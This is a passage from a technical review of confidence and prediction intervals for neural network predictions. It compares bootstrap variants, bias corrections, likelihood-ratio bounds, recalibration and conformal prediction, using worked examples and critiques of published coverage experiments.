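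With the seed gone, the data variance is all that the interval has to capture. Huang and colleagues offer two ways to measure it:

- **Batching** splits the data into $m$ separate parts, computes the corrected predictor on each, and treats the $m$ results like $m$ measurements of one quantity. The interval is their mean plus and minus $t_{m-1}$ times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt m$. The parts don't overlap, so duplicates never arise, but each network learns from only $1/m$ of the data and may be more biased as a result.
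- **The cheap bootstrap** computes the corrected predictor once on all the data and once on each of $R$ resamples, then applies Lam's formula.

Either method can work with four training runs, but the experiments used eight runs on a quarter of the data each ($m = 4$) and ten runs on full-size datasets ($R = 4$).

Huang and colleagues prove that the coverage of both intervals approaches the stated level as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the networks are wide enough for the kernel to stay fixed and that they train to convergence on all the data at once. The guarantee is for coverage of the limiting predictor $h^*$, which keeps the bias from any weight penalty that remains.

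They tested the intervals on two functions of 2, 4, 8 or 16 inputs, with each input drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. For each function they used four dataset sizes from 128 to 1,024 examples. They ran 100 repetitions per setting and checked whether the interval contained the truth at one test point, the center of the input region. The table gives the range over the 16 settings.

| True function | Method | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 90% |
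|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of $\sin x_j$ | Batching | 95–99% | 92–96% |
| Sum of $\sin x_j$ | Cheap bootstrap | 97–100% | 94–99% |
| Sum of $x_j \sin x_j$ | Batching | 94–100% | 88–97% |
| Sum of $x_j \sin x_j$ | Cheap bootstrap | 94–100% | 87–100% |

This was an easy test. Between 0 and 0.2, $\sin x$ differs from $x$ by at most 0.0013, so the first function is almost a straight line. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, while the function with two inputs ranges from 0 to 0.4. The center of the region also has the most data around it. With 100 repetitions, a measured coverage of 95% is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 89% to 98%. The experiment compared the methods only with Monte Carlo dropout, not with an ordinary bootstrap.

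The cheap bootstrap's intervals were also wider than the theory implies. If both methods measured the same variance correctly, the batching intervals would be about 12% wider, because their multiplier has one degree of freedom fewer. Instead the cheap bootstrap's intervals were 1.3 to 1.6 times as wide as batching's for the first function and 2.8 to 4.9 times as wide for the second. Batching still had about the right coverage, so the resampled networks must have varied too much. Losing 37% of the distinct examples is a likely reason, as in El Karoui and Purdom's regressions, and imperfect cancellation of the seed may be another.

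The extra width also hid a bias in the cheap bootstrap's intervals. For the second function with four inputs, the true value at the test point is 0.0399, but its intervals were centered on average at 0.0370 with 128 examples and at 0.0373 with 1,024. The error barely changed while the 95% intervals narrowed from 0.044 to 0.017, and the coverage of the 90% intervals fell from 98% to 87%. If both trends continued, 16 times as much data would make the half-width smaller than the error, and the intervals would miss the truth more often than not. Huang and colleagues describe the centers as consistent with the truth. The cause of the offset isn't clear, though the batching intervals on the same problem were centered within 0.0004 of the true value.

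Huang and colleagues also tested the cheap bootstrap on the Boston, Concrete and Energy data. They set aside one recorded outcome, treated it as the truth, added fresh artificial noise to the other outcomes 40 times, and built an interval each time. The 95% intervals covered the chosen outcome in 92.5% to 100% of repetitions at 15 test points. But the recorded outcome differs from the true mean by real noise that no network could have learned, and this gap is the same in all 40 repetitions. Coverage of 100% therefore mainly shows that the intervals were wide enough to span the gap.

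The main obstacle to ordinary use is the width requirement. The networks had 32 hidden units per layer for every training example, so a dataset of 50,000 examples would need 1.6 million units per layer. In ordinary networks, the errors may not cancel at all, because Summers and Dinneen found that even a tiny change can act like a new seed. If training on different outcomes has the same effect, the main and auxiliary networks will have unrelated errors, and subtracting one from the other will add variance.

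### One network that imitates many

*Neural Bootstrapper* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) introduces NeuBoots, which needs only one training run. The method builds on the weighted bootstrap described earlier by training a network that takes the random weights as an extra input.

A network's last layer combines a few hundred features that the earlier layers compute. NeuBoots divides the training examples into as many blocks as there are features, and matches each block to one feature. In every pass through the data, it draws a random weight for each block, with an average of 1, and multiplies both the matching feature and the training errors of the block's examples by that weight. This teaches the network how its predictions should change when some examples count for more than others. To make 100 bootstrap predictions, the analyst computes the features once, multiplies them by each of 100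 random sets of weights, and reruns only the last layer each time. This took 1.9 seconds on the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 112 seconds for 100 predictions by Monte Carlo dropout.

Shin and colleagues compared NeuBoots with a standard bootstrap of 1,000 networks on curves with one input. They report that NeuBoots' 95% intervals covered the true function close to 95% of the time at each input value, about as well as the standard bootstrap. In the comparison by Madrid Padilla and colleagues, which used 2 to 10 inputs, NeuBoots' 95% intervals had coverage between 50% and 95%.

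All the method's predictions come from one training run, so their spread cannot include the full variation between runs, and an interval around that one network's prediction will tend to be too narrow. The predictions also share the same features, which would differ between real resamples. Positive weights have little effect on a network that fits every outcome exactly (see the section on interpolation). Every draw also has the bias of the same design and penalty.

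### Random functions as priors

Prior functions make the networks in an ensemble disagree far from the training data. The analyst adds a different fixed random function to each network's output, then trains the network so that the sum fits the data. Each network learns to cancel its random function near the data but not elsewhere, so the ensemble's predictions differ there.

The ensembles of Dwaracherla and colleagues that match the Bayesian posterior in linear regression, described earlier, combine prior functions with a bootstrap that adds noise to the outcomes. A theorem in the same paper puts a number on what the bootstrap contributes. Suppose there are $T$ examples and the signal-to-noise ratio in direction $i$ is $\gamma_i$, with average $\bar\gamma$. An ensemble with prior functions but no added noise, if its center is correct, differs from the posterior by at least

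$$\frac12\sum_i \ln\frac{1+T\bar\gamma}{1+T\gamma_i},$$

measured by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal. With two directions, ratios of 1.9 and 0.1, and 100 examples, it is 0.79, roughly the penalty for reporting half the correct standard deviation of a single quantity.

Matching a posterior does not guarantee coverage at a fixed truth. Suppose the prior for some quantity is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data measure the quantity with an error of the same size. The posterior mean is then half the measurement. The 95% interval covers the true value 99% of the time if that value is 0, but only 41% of the time if it is 3. Averaged over the prior, coverage is 95%. The prior biases the estimate towards zero, and the added noise and random functions do not remove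 this bias. The analyst also has to choose the scale of the random functions, which sets the width of the interval wherever data are scarce.

Nor does the approach economize on networks, since every member needs a full training run.

### Refits with a single best solution

The seed matters because a network's training error has many low points, and different runs stop at different ones. Du, Barut and Jin (2021) avoid this in *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* by using a model whose training problem is convex, so every low point is a global minimum.

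They start with an image classifier that scores small patches of the picture. In an ordinary network, the patch filters multiply the weights of the next layer, which makes the training problem non-convex. The convex version treats each product as a single block of weights, collects the blocks in a matrix $A$, and penalizes the sum of $A$'s singular values. This penalty favors low-rank matrices, the structure that shared filters would have produced.

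This removes training-run variance. It also speeds up each refit, because the analyst can start from the previous resample's solution and still reach the right answer. Du and colleagues say that this cuts training iterations by a factor of ten. They point out that the same shortcut would be invalid for an ordinary network, which would settle near the previous solution and so carry over information from examples that the new resample doesn't contain. They still use 100 or more resamples, though a handful should be enough with Lam's formula, since the seed no longer adds variance.

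The convex model has only two layers. For harder tasks, Du and colleagues feed it features from the last convolutional layer of a network trained on other images. The bootstrap then treats those features as fixed, which they consider valid as long as that network never saw the training data. If no such network exists, they suggest training one on the data and then retraining it on unrelated images until its accuracy on the original task drops to chance. They have no proof for this variant.

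Du and colleagues first prove that, as the data grow, the resampled predictions vary around the original one in the same way as the original varies around the best penalized model for the whole population. That model can differ from the truth, and they note that this theorem alone doesn't make the confidence intervals correct. Their second theorem closes the gap only if some function classifies the data perfectly and a linear two-layer network with finitely many filters can represent it. Real images rarely meet these conditions, so the bias of the simpler model remains.

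The experiments measure the average length of the 95% intervals, with shorter counted as better, but not their coverage. On pictures of cats and dogs, the average length was 0.065 for the convex model, 0.072 for a bootstrap of ordinary networks and 0.129 for an ensemble of 20 networks. The convex model also made better predictions, assigning higher probability to the correct labels. But removing the training-run variance shortens intervals whether or not they are centered near the true value.

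## Can the bias be removed or allowed for?

An analyst can shrink the bias of a network's prediction, estimate and subtract it, widen the interval to allow for it, or estimate a different quantity that the bias affects less. Each option requires a wider interval, more data or more computation, as well as an assumption about $f$.

### Regularizing less than accuracy would want

Tuning a network for accuracy leaves a bias of about the same order as the standard deviation. Undersmoothing uses a weaker penalty or longer training than is best for accuracy, which reduces the bias and increases the variance. Predictions get worse, but coverage improves because resampling can measure variance but mostly misses bias.

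Ridge regression shows the trade exactly. In an example from Sluijterman (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled so that a penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every coefficient by the same factor. The estimate of a coefficient $\beta$ then averages $\beta/(1+\lambda)$, with standard deviation $\sigma/(1+\lambda)$, so

$$\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{standard deviation}} = \frac{\lambda\beta}{\sigma}.$$

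If all coefficients have the same size, the most accurate penalty is $\sigma^2/\beta^2$. When the coefficients are as large as the noise ($\beta=\sigma$), this penalty is $\lambda = 1$, the bias equals one standard deviation of the estimate, and a 95% interval covers the truth 83% of the time. Cutting the penalty to a tenth of that value raises coverage to 94.9% but makes the interval 82% wider.

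Reducing the bias widens the interval more when there are more inputs. When the window smoother described earlier has one input, halving the window from its most accurate width cuts the bias from 0.5 to 0.09 standard deviations and widens the interval by 41%. With eight inputs, lowering the bias only from 1.4 to 0.5 standard deviations doubles the interval's width.

It is also hard to know how much to undersmooth, because held-out error identifies the most accurate setting but there is no comparable way to find the right amount. In theory, the window only has to shrink faster than the most accurate one as the data grow. If it shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/5}$, the ratio of bias to standard deviation falls as $n^{-1/8}$, so a hundred times more data reduces the ratio by only 44%.

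A neural network trained without any penalty still misses whatever the limited data can't determine, and the bootstrap's variance estimates become unreliable when the network nearly interpolates its training data. Weakening the penalty may also have little effect. In *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) varied the penalty on bootstrapped networks from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. The bootstrap intervals remained overconfident and seemed insensitive to the choice, possibly because the penalty hardly affected how smooth the networks were.

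### Subtracting an estimate of the bias

The basic interval already corrects for bias once, because it subtracts the bias estimated by retraining. In the earlier example, where the network recovers a share $s$ of a component of size 1, this reduces the bias from $-(1-s)$ to $-(1-s)^2$.

The analyst can repeat this correction by training a network on outcomes simulated from the corrected prediction, measuring how far its prediction falls short of the original network's, and adding that shortfall to the corrected prediction. After $k$ corrections the remaining bias is $-(1-s)^{k+1}$. A linear smoother corrected $k$ times multiplies both the signal and the noise in the component by $1-(1-s)^{k+1}$, so the noise grows as the bias shrinks.

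The table continues the earlier example, in which the standard deviation is 0.1 when $s=0.8$ and 0.025 when $s=0.2$. The coverage columns assume a 95% interval whose width matches the corrected prediction.

| Corrections | Bias, $s=0.8$ | Standard deviation | Coverage | Bias, $s=0.2$ | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.100 | 48% | −0.80 | 0.025 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.120 | 94% | −0.64 | 0.045 | 0% |
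| 5 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 95% | −0.26 | 0.092 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 95% | −0.09 | 0.114 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.125 | 95% | −0.01 | 0.124 | 95% |

One correction is nearly enough for a component that the network has mostly learned. The basic interval reached only 88% in that case because it kept the width of the uncorrected prediction. A mostly unlearned component needs ten or twenty corrections, which also amplify the noise in every other component with the same share, including components that contribute nothing to $f$. Ten corrections multiply that noise variance by 21. As the number of corrections grows, the prediction approaches the unpenalized fit, including its noise, just as it does under extreme undersmoothing.

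The computation grows quickly for neural networks. Each correction compares two networks, so the analyst has to average over seeds to keep random training differences from distorting the comparison. With 20 seeds per average, ten corrections take 220 training runs. Measuring the variance of the corrected prediction with 100 resamples takes another 22,000 runs.

The arithmetic also assumes that every retrained network loses the same share of the component, which holds for linear smoothers but not necessarily for ordinary networks. Repeating the correction never removes the bias caused by gaps between the training inputs, because retraining doesn't reveal it.

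### Widening the interval by a bound on the error

Someone who knows a limit on the bias can keep the interval's center and use a larger multiplier. If the bias is at most half a standard deviation, a multiplier of 2.18 instead of 1.96 gives at least 95% coverage. Armstrong and Kolesár recommend this adjustment at the most accurate window. The multiplier rises to 2.65 for a limit of one standard deviation and 3.64 for two. They derive their limit on the bias from an assumed limit on how sharply $f$ can curve.

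Madrid Padilla and colleagues instead try to estimate from held-out data how far their networks are from $f$. They construct an interval with nominal level $1-\alpha$ as follows.

1. Split the examples into four equal parts, and train a network $\hat f$ on the first.
2. Compute the errors of $\hat f$ on the second part. Train another network, $\hat g$, to predict the squared errors, and use its output as the noise variance at each input. Divide each error by $\sqrt{\hat g(x)}$ to put all the errors on one scale.
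3. Simulate new outcomes for the inputs of the third part by adding $\sqrt{\hat g(x)}$ times a randomly drawn scaled error to $\hat f(x)$. Train a new network on these outcomes, and repeat $B_1 + B_2$ times.
4. Compute the mean squared error of each of the first $B_1$ refits on the real outcomes in the fourth part, and take the $1-\alpha/(4B_2)$ quantile of these errors.
5. Subtract the estimated average noise variance and add allowances for chance. Call the result $a$.
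6. Average the other $B_2$ refits, and report this average plus and minus

$$\Delta = 2\sqrt{\frac{a}{\alpha B_2}} + b.$$

The bias can show up in step 4. The real outcomes in the fourth part still contain the detail that the refits have lost, so this loss raises the refits' held-out error even if they all agree. However, the center is an average of refits trained on simulated outcomes, so it has a larger bias than $\hat f$, like the center of a percentile interval.

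The theorem guarantees that, for a new dataset and a randomly chosen new input, the interval contains the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It assumes that the outcomes never exceed a known limit and that the networks minimize their training error exactly. For the intervals to shrink as data accumulate, it also assumes that $f$ and the noise variance are compositions of smooth functions. The guarantee is only an average over inputs. Since $\Delta$ is the same everywhere, the intervals can miss the truth at every sharp peak and still reach $1-\alpha$ on average by containing it more often where $f$ is flat.

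The constants are a bigger problem. At the 95% level, the theorem sets $b$ to 132 times a refit's typical distance from $f$, so if the refits are typically off by 0.1, the half-width is above 13. A corollary allows $b = 1/(100\log^2 n)$ instead once $n$ is large enough. With 20,000 examples this $b$ is about 0.0001, which by the theorem's constants is enough only if the refits are typically within a millionth of $f$.

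So the proof doesn't explain why these intervals had nearly the right coverage in the tests described earlier. Most of the intervals' width probably came from the allowances for chance in step 5, which depend on the largest outcome, the number of examples and the number of refits, but not on the bias. With 20,000 examples, $B_2 = 1{,}000$ as in the experiments, and a largest outcome of 3.5, the allowances add about 2 to $a$ and give a half-width of 0.4. Raising $B_2$ a hundredfold would make the interval about a ninth as wide without changing the bias.

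Madrid Padilla and colleagues also tested a version that estimates $b$ from the data and keeps the factor of 132. In their first test problem with 20,000 examples, chance errors in that estimate alone should produce a half-width of around 10, for a function whose values span less than 3. The reported 95% intervals averaged only 36% of the function's range in length, so the experiments can't have used the formula as printed.

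### Widths that need no resampling

Some methods get the interval's width from the fitted network. *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) builds the interval from the values the network could have predicted at $x$ while still fitting the data well.

One method copies the trained network and trains the copy to reproduce the original's predictions on the training inputs, but with a prediction at $x$ that is higher by 1 (on outcomes scaled before training). It then mixes the two networks' outputs in varying proportions, so that the prediction at $x$ gradually rises, and computes how much the fit to the recorded outcomes worsens. A value $c$ for the prediction at $x$ stays in the 95% interval as long as twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Repeating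 the procedure with a prediction lower by 1 gives the lower end of the interval.

If the noise has a known variance $\sigma^2$, and the mixture contains a proportion $m$ of the copy, twice the drop is

$$T = \frac{m^2 D - 2mE}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $D$ is the sum over the training inputs of the squared differences between the copy's and the original's predictions, and $E$ is the sum of each unsquared difference times the original's error at that input. Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$, $D = 0.5$, and the full copy predicts 0.8 more than the original at $x$. If $E = 0$, the interval extends 0.22 in each direction.

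Now suppose the network has flattened a peak, so that the recorded outcomes nearby lie mostly above its predictions, and $E = 0.1$. Raising the prediction improves the fit at first, while lowering it worsens the fit immediately, so the interval extends 0.43 upward and 0.11 downward. A bootstrap over retrained networks does not use this evidence when it centers its interval on the prediction.

The likelihood-ratio method widens intervals where data are scarce, because there the copy of the network can change its prediction without much affecting its fit to the training data. A network trained on 80 noisy points from the curve $2x^2$, with a gap around zero, was biased in the gap. The likelihood-ratio interval extended towards the truth, while an ensemble of ten networks gave an interval symmetric around the biased prediction. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, rotating an image by 90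 degrees gave an interval from 0.05 to 1.00 for the probability that it showed a one.

These demonstrations each use a single dataset, so they don't measure coverage over repeated experiments. The theorem behind the 3.84 threshold also assumes that the training procedure can reach the true function. A strong penalty breaks that assumption and also narrows the interval, since the copy can no longer move far. In one demonstration, a stronger penalty did give narrower intervals. The method therefore allows for bias that the network could undo with some loss of fit, but not for bias that its training prevents it from undoing.

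It also needs two more training runs for every input, or 2,000 for a thousand inputs, although it takes less compute than an ensemble for a single interval. With large datasets, random differences between training runs can also easily exceed the threshold. For 50,000 examples, the threshold corresponds to a change of 0.00004 in the average log-likelihood per example.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori avoid retraining altogether. At a minimum of the penalized training error, calculus gives the rate at which the prediction at $x$ would change if one recorded outcome $y_i$ changed. Their bound at confidence level $1-\delta$ is, apart from smaller terms,

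$$\bigl|\hat f(x) - \mathbb{E}\hat f(x)\bigr| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi^2}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\;\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial \hat f(x)}{\partial y_i}\right)^2}.$$

Computing the sum directly would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network, so they instead solve the corresponding equations step by step, with each step taking about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The derivatives exist only if the trained weights respond smoothly to small changes in the outcomes. Experiments by Summers and Dinneen make this doubtful for full training runs from scratch.

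The left side of the bound leaves out the bias, as the paper acknowledges. For ridge regression, the paper gives the missing term as the penalty times a quantity that depends on the true coefficients, so it can't be computed from the data. In practice, the large multiplier helps. At 99% it is 5.1 standard deviations, while normal errors need only 2.6, so the interval can keep 99% coverage with a bias of up to 2.8 standard deviations.

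The method was compared with a bootstrap on smooth random functions of 10 or 100 inputs, with each setting repeated five times. The nominal level was 99%.

| Examples | Their method, 10 inputs | Bootstrap, 10 inputs | Their method, 100 inputs | Bootstrap, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 62% | 84% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 57% | 80% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 83% | 96% | 59% |
| 20,000 | 90% | 83% | 94% | 61% |

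Their intervals were on average 2 to 16 times as wide as the bootstrap's, yet they reached 99% coverage in only one of the eight settings. The comparison is unfair to the bootstrap because it used only ten resamples. Even under ideal conditions, the range of ten resampled predictions covers the truth only 82% of the time, so the two results of 83% are as good as that bootstrap could get, but the results with 100 inputs are real failures.

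A third approach fits a small model on top of frozen networks. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, want the ratio $r(x)$ between the probabilities of an event $x$ under two physical processes. They train $M$ networks $f_i$, freeze them, and model the ratio as

$$\log r(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x).$$

They then fit the weights $w_i$ on separate data. With a few dozen weights and thousands of examples, standard large-sample formulas give the weights' covariance matrix $C$, and the variance of $\log r(x)$ is $\sum_{ij} f_i(x)\,C_{ij}\,f_j(x)$.

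Fitting the weights can remove some of the bias that remains in an equal-weight average. If every network recovers 80% of each component, weights that add up to 1.25 recover the whole function. But if the networks all recover 80% of one component and 20% of another, the same weights bring the second only to 25%, and no other weights fully recover both. The guarantee therefore assumes that some weighted combination of the networks equals the true log ratio.

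The first coverage test used two normal distributions with means 0.1 and −0.1, where $\log r(x)$ is exactly $0.2x$. Benevedes and Thaler trained each ensemble ten times and refitted its weights on 300 fresh datasets. Intervals from ensembles of two or four networks missed the truth too often, but coverage was close to nominal with sixteen. The second test used simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from quarks and gluons. The true ratio was unknown, so they tested intervals for the fraction of quark jets in a mixture. With 32 networks trained on resamples, coverage was close to nominal. An equal-weight average of such networks was clearly biased, and its intervals missed the truth too often. Networks that were each trained on a separate 1/32 of the data also did worse, presumably because each one learned too little.

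Here the bootstrap is used only to make the networks differ, and its spread doesn't affect the interval's width. But adding networks doesn't always help, because it also adds weights, and the large-sample formulas fail again when there are too many weights for the data.

### Asking about an average instead

A network's bias does much less harm to an estimate of a population average than to a prediction for one individual. For example, a retailer may want to know how much mailing a catalog raises purchases on average. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018) proved in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference* that networks can give valid confidence intervals for such averages.

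Let $\hat\mu(x)$ be a network's prediction of what a customer with characteristics $x$ spends after getting the catalog. Averaging $\hat\mu(x)$ over all customers passes the network's bias straight into the result. The standard remedy uses another network, $\hat p(x)$, for the probability that such a customer got the catalog. With $t = 1$ for customers who got it and $t=0$ for the rest, the analyst averages

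$$\hat\mu(x) + \frac{t\,\bigl(y - \hat\mu(x)\bigr)}{\hat p(x)}.$$

The added term uses the errors on customers who did get the catalog to correct the prediction, and weights them to represent everyone. If the analyst fits both networks on separate data, the remaining bias is the average of

$$\frac{\bigl(\hat\mu(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)\bigl(\hat p(x)-p(x)\bigr)}{\hat p(x)},$$

where $\mu$ and $p$ are the true functions. It is a product of two errors, so it is small when both are moderately small.

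Suppose there are 10,000 customers, half of whom got the catalog, and purchases have a standard deviation of 1. If $\hat\mu$ is too high by 0.1 everywhere, the plain average is off by 0.1 with a standard error of at most about 0.014, so its 95% interval practically never covers the truth. If $\hat\mu$ is still too high by 0.1 and $\hat p$ is 0.52 instead of 0.50, the corrected average is off by only 0.004, and its 95% interval covers the truth 94% of the time.

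The bias becomes negligible next to the standard error only if each network's typical error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Farrell and colleagues proved that ordinary fully connected networks can do this without splitting the data. Their bound on the squared error falls as $n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}$, apart from logarithms, where $d$ is the number of continuous inputs and $\beta$ is the number of bounded derivatives of the true function. This is fast enough only if $\beta > d$.

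Their application had about 300,000 consumers and 150 recorded characteristics, and few people would confidently assume that the true function has more than 150 derivatives. The intervals may still be good, since the theorem's condition is only sufficient and many of the characteristics may not be continuous. But the bound also contains the eighth power of $\log n$, which is about 600 million for this dataset, so it guarantees nothing at that size. Even a valid interval for the average doesn't show how far $\hat\mu(x)$ is from the truth for any one customer.

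### Why the data can't set the width alone

Under most standard smoothness assumptions, no method can use the data to make a confidence interval for $f(x)$ short when $f$ is smooth and long when it is rough, and still guarantee coverage. The statistician Mark Low proved the basic result in 1997, and a small example shows why.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples with noise of standard deviation 1. The function $f$ is either flat at 0 or has a bump of height 0.5 at $x$ that covers four examples. The average of those four outcomes has a standard error of 0.5, as large as the bump, so we can't reliably tell from the data whether the bump is there. A 95% interval must contain 0 in at least 95% of datasets when $f$ is flat, and 0.5 in at least 95% of datasets when the bump is there. Datasets from the two cases are so similar that, even when $f$ is flat, the interval must contain both values, and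 so be at least 0.5 long, at least 52% of the time. If we knew that $f$ was flat, we could average all 10,000 outcomes and report an interval about 0.04 long.

The review *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (2012) extends this to Besov balls, a broad family of smoothness classes, where intervals at a given $x$ can't adapt even if there are only two classes to choose between. It also notes that, in general, an interval centered on an estimator that adapts well for accuracy either covers poorly or is longer than necessary. This is a concern for intervals centered on a network's predictions, because tuning on held-out data is meant to make the network that kind of estimator.

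Some assumptions do allow adaptation. *An adaptation theory for nonparametric confidence intervals* constructs an interval that keeps its coverage over the largest class of functions and is shorter over smaller classes, as far as a lower bound on its length permits. Knowing the shape of $f$ can also help. If $f$ can only rise with $x$, it cannot have an isolated bump, because it would have to fall again on the other side.

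Otherwise the analyst has to state how narrow a bump the interval should allow for. If knowledge of the subject rules out bumps that cover fewer than 400 of the 10,000 examples, the height of a bump that can go undetected in the noise falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and so does the interval's minimum length.

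## What does recalibration on held-out data guarantee?

An analyst can measure a network's errors on held-out examples and adjust the width of its intervals until they contain the intended share of outcomes. These errors include the bias that the spread of retrained networks misses, so recalibration can repair prediction intervals, which are meant to contain a new observation $y$, even if the network predicts poorly. It can't repair confidence intervals in the same way, because they are meant to contain $f(x)$, which nobody observes even on held-out examples.

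### Rescaling the spread

The simplest repair multiplies the spread by a fitted factor. Palmer, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models*, also add a constant. If $u(x)$ is the standard deviation of the bootstrapped models' predictions at $x$, they replace it with

$$a\,u(x) + b.$$

To find $a$ and $b$, they train the ensemble on four fifths of the training data and record its errors on the remaining fifth, using 20 such splits. They then choose the values that make the recorded errors most likely under a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $a\,u(x)+b$. Without $b$, the best $a$ would be the root mean square of the errors after dividing each by its spread $u(x)$.

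They tested the result on data not used in the fit. If the error bars are right, the error divided by the error bar has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives this standard deviation for three kinds of model on a dataset of calculated energy barriers for impurities diffusing through metals, with 408 metal-impurity pairs. The coverage columns are calculated from the standard deviation, assuming normal errors.

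| Bootstrapped models | Error ÷ error bar, raw | Error ÷ error bar, rescaled | Coverage at 95%, raw | Coverage at 95%, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.71 | 0.98 | 99% | 95% |
| Gaussian processes | 2.18 | 0.96 | 63% | 96% |
| Ridge regression | 1.57 | 1.06 | 79% | 94% |

The raw spread was too wide for one kind of model and too narrow for the others, so no single correction factor works for all of them. The fit has to be redone for each model and dataset.

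The ridge regression error bars were still poor at telling reliable predictions from unreliable ones, even though the ridge regression row looks like a success. After rescaling, the typical error should increase by one unit for each unit increase in the error bar, but it increased by only 0.6. Palmer and colleagues expected trouble with ridge regression because linear models' errors come mostly from bias, which the bootstrap's spread doesn't track.

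Noisy outcomes have a similar effect. When Palmer and colleagues added noise of up to half the standard deviation of the outcomes to a simulated dataset, the fitted $a$ fell from 0.45 to 0.17 and $b$ rose from 0.07 to 0.41. The interval then has almost the same width everywhere. That is reasonable if noise causes most of the error, but the ensemble's disagreement no longer contributes much to the width.

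The test on neural networks was small, using only 25 tiny networks on the diffusion data. The rescaled error bars matched the errors wherever there were enough points to check. *Uncertainty calibration in molecular machine learning* (2026) reports a larger comparison on two chemistry datasets, QM9 and WS22. The raw uncertainties of deep ensembles and of evidential regression were systematically wrong, and simple rescaling fixed them without retraining. In a test that simulated choosing new molecules for computationally demanding calculations, the rescaled uncertainties reduced the number of selected training points by more than 20%.

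A single factor for all inputs can only be right on average. Suppose the true error equals the spread at half of the inputs and is three times the spread at the other half, where the networks share a bias. The fitted factor is $\sqrt{(1+9)/2} = 2.24$. If the errors are normal in each half, a nominal 95% interval covers almost every outcome in the first half and 86% in the second.

### Counting instead of fitting

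Conformal prediction does not assume normal errors, and its guarantee holds for any sample size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes its simplest form, split conformal prediction.

1. Train the network on one part of the data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each of the $m$ examples in the other part, the calibration set, compute a score that measures how badly the network did. The usual score is the absolute error $|y_i - \hat f(x_i)|$.
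3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$, where $1-\alpha$ is the nominal level and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
4. Report the interval $\hat f(x) \pm \hat q$ for a new input $x$.

Suppose a network predicts house prices, and its absolute errors on 19 calibration houses, in thousands of dollars, are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 24, 27, 31, 36, 44 and 90. A 90% interval uses the 18th smallest error, because $0.9 \times (19 + 1) = 18$, so $\hat q = 44$. If the network predicts 310 for a new house, the interval runs from 266 to 354.

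To see why this works, we can add the new house's error to the list, making 20 errors. If all 20 houses come from the same population, the new house's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The house's price falls outside the interval only if its error is larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19, so that it ranks 19th or 20th. That has a probability of $2/20$, so coverage is 90%.

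The argument holds however good or bad the network is, since a biased network has larger errors and therefore gets a wider interval. The examples need not be independent, only exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. A similar rank argument gave the coverage of the range of a few bootstrap predictions, but it required unbiased predictions and resamples that imitate fresh data perfectly. Here the calibration examples come from the same source as the new one.

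The $m+1$ in step 3 is the finite-sample correction. With ten calibration examples, the 9th smallest error is the 90% quantile of the list, but a new error exceeds it with probability $2/11$, so using it gives only 82% coverage. The corrected rule uses the 10th smallest and gives 91%. With fewer than nine examples, the position given by the rule is past the end of the list, and the only valid 90% interval is infinitely wide. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99 examples.

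The guarantee also requires that the calibration examples had no influence on the network. Using them to decide when to stop training, for example, makes the network's errors on them smaller than its errors on new data.

Absolute errors give an interval of the same width everywhere. To vary the width, the analyst can divide each error by the ensemble's spread at that input and report $\hat f(x) \pm \hat q\,u(x)$. This is the rescaled bootstrap again, with the factor $\hat q$ found by counting. Average coverage is guaranteed even if the spread is meaningless, but an uninformative spread makes the intervals needlessly wide. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

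### The luck of one calibration set

The 90% above is an average over calibration sets as well as new houses. An analyst has only one calibration set, and if the model's errors on it happen to be unusually small, the interval will be too narrow. With 19 calibration examples, the interval's true coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across calibration sets, and about one set in twelve gives an interval that covers less than 80% of new outcomes. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is just under 1 point.

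A stricter guarantee would be that coverage is at least 90% for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, propose this kind of guarantee for ensembles. For each held-out example, they take the interval between the ensemble's $q$ and $1-q$ quantiles, and lower $q$ until at most a share $\alpha$ of the held-out outcomes fall outside their intervals. With high probability over datasets, the share of new outcomes that fall outside their intervals is then at most $\alpha$ plus a gap. They leave the size of the gap to future work, but expect it to be small because the procedure fits only one number.

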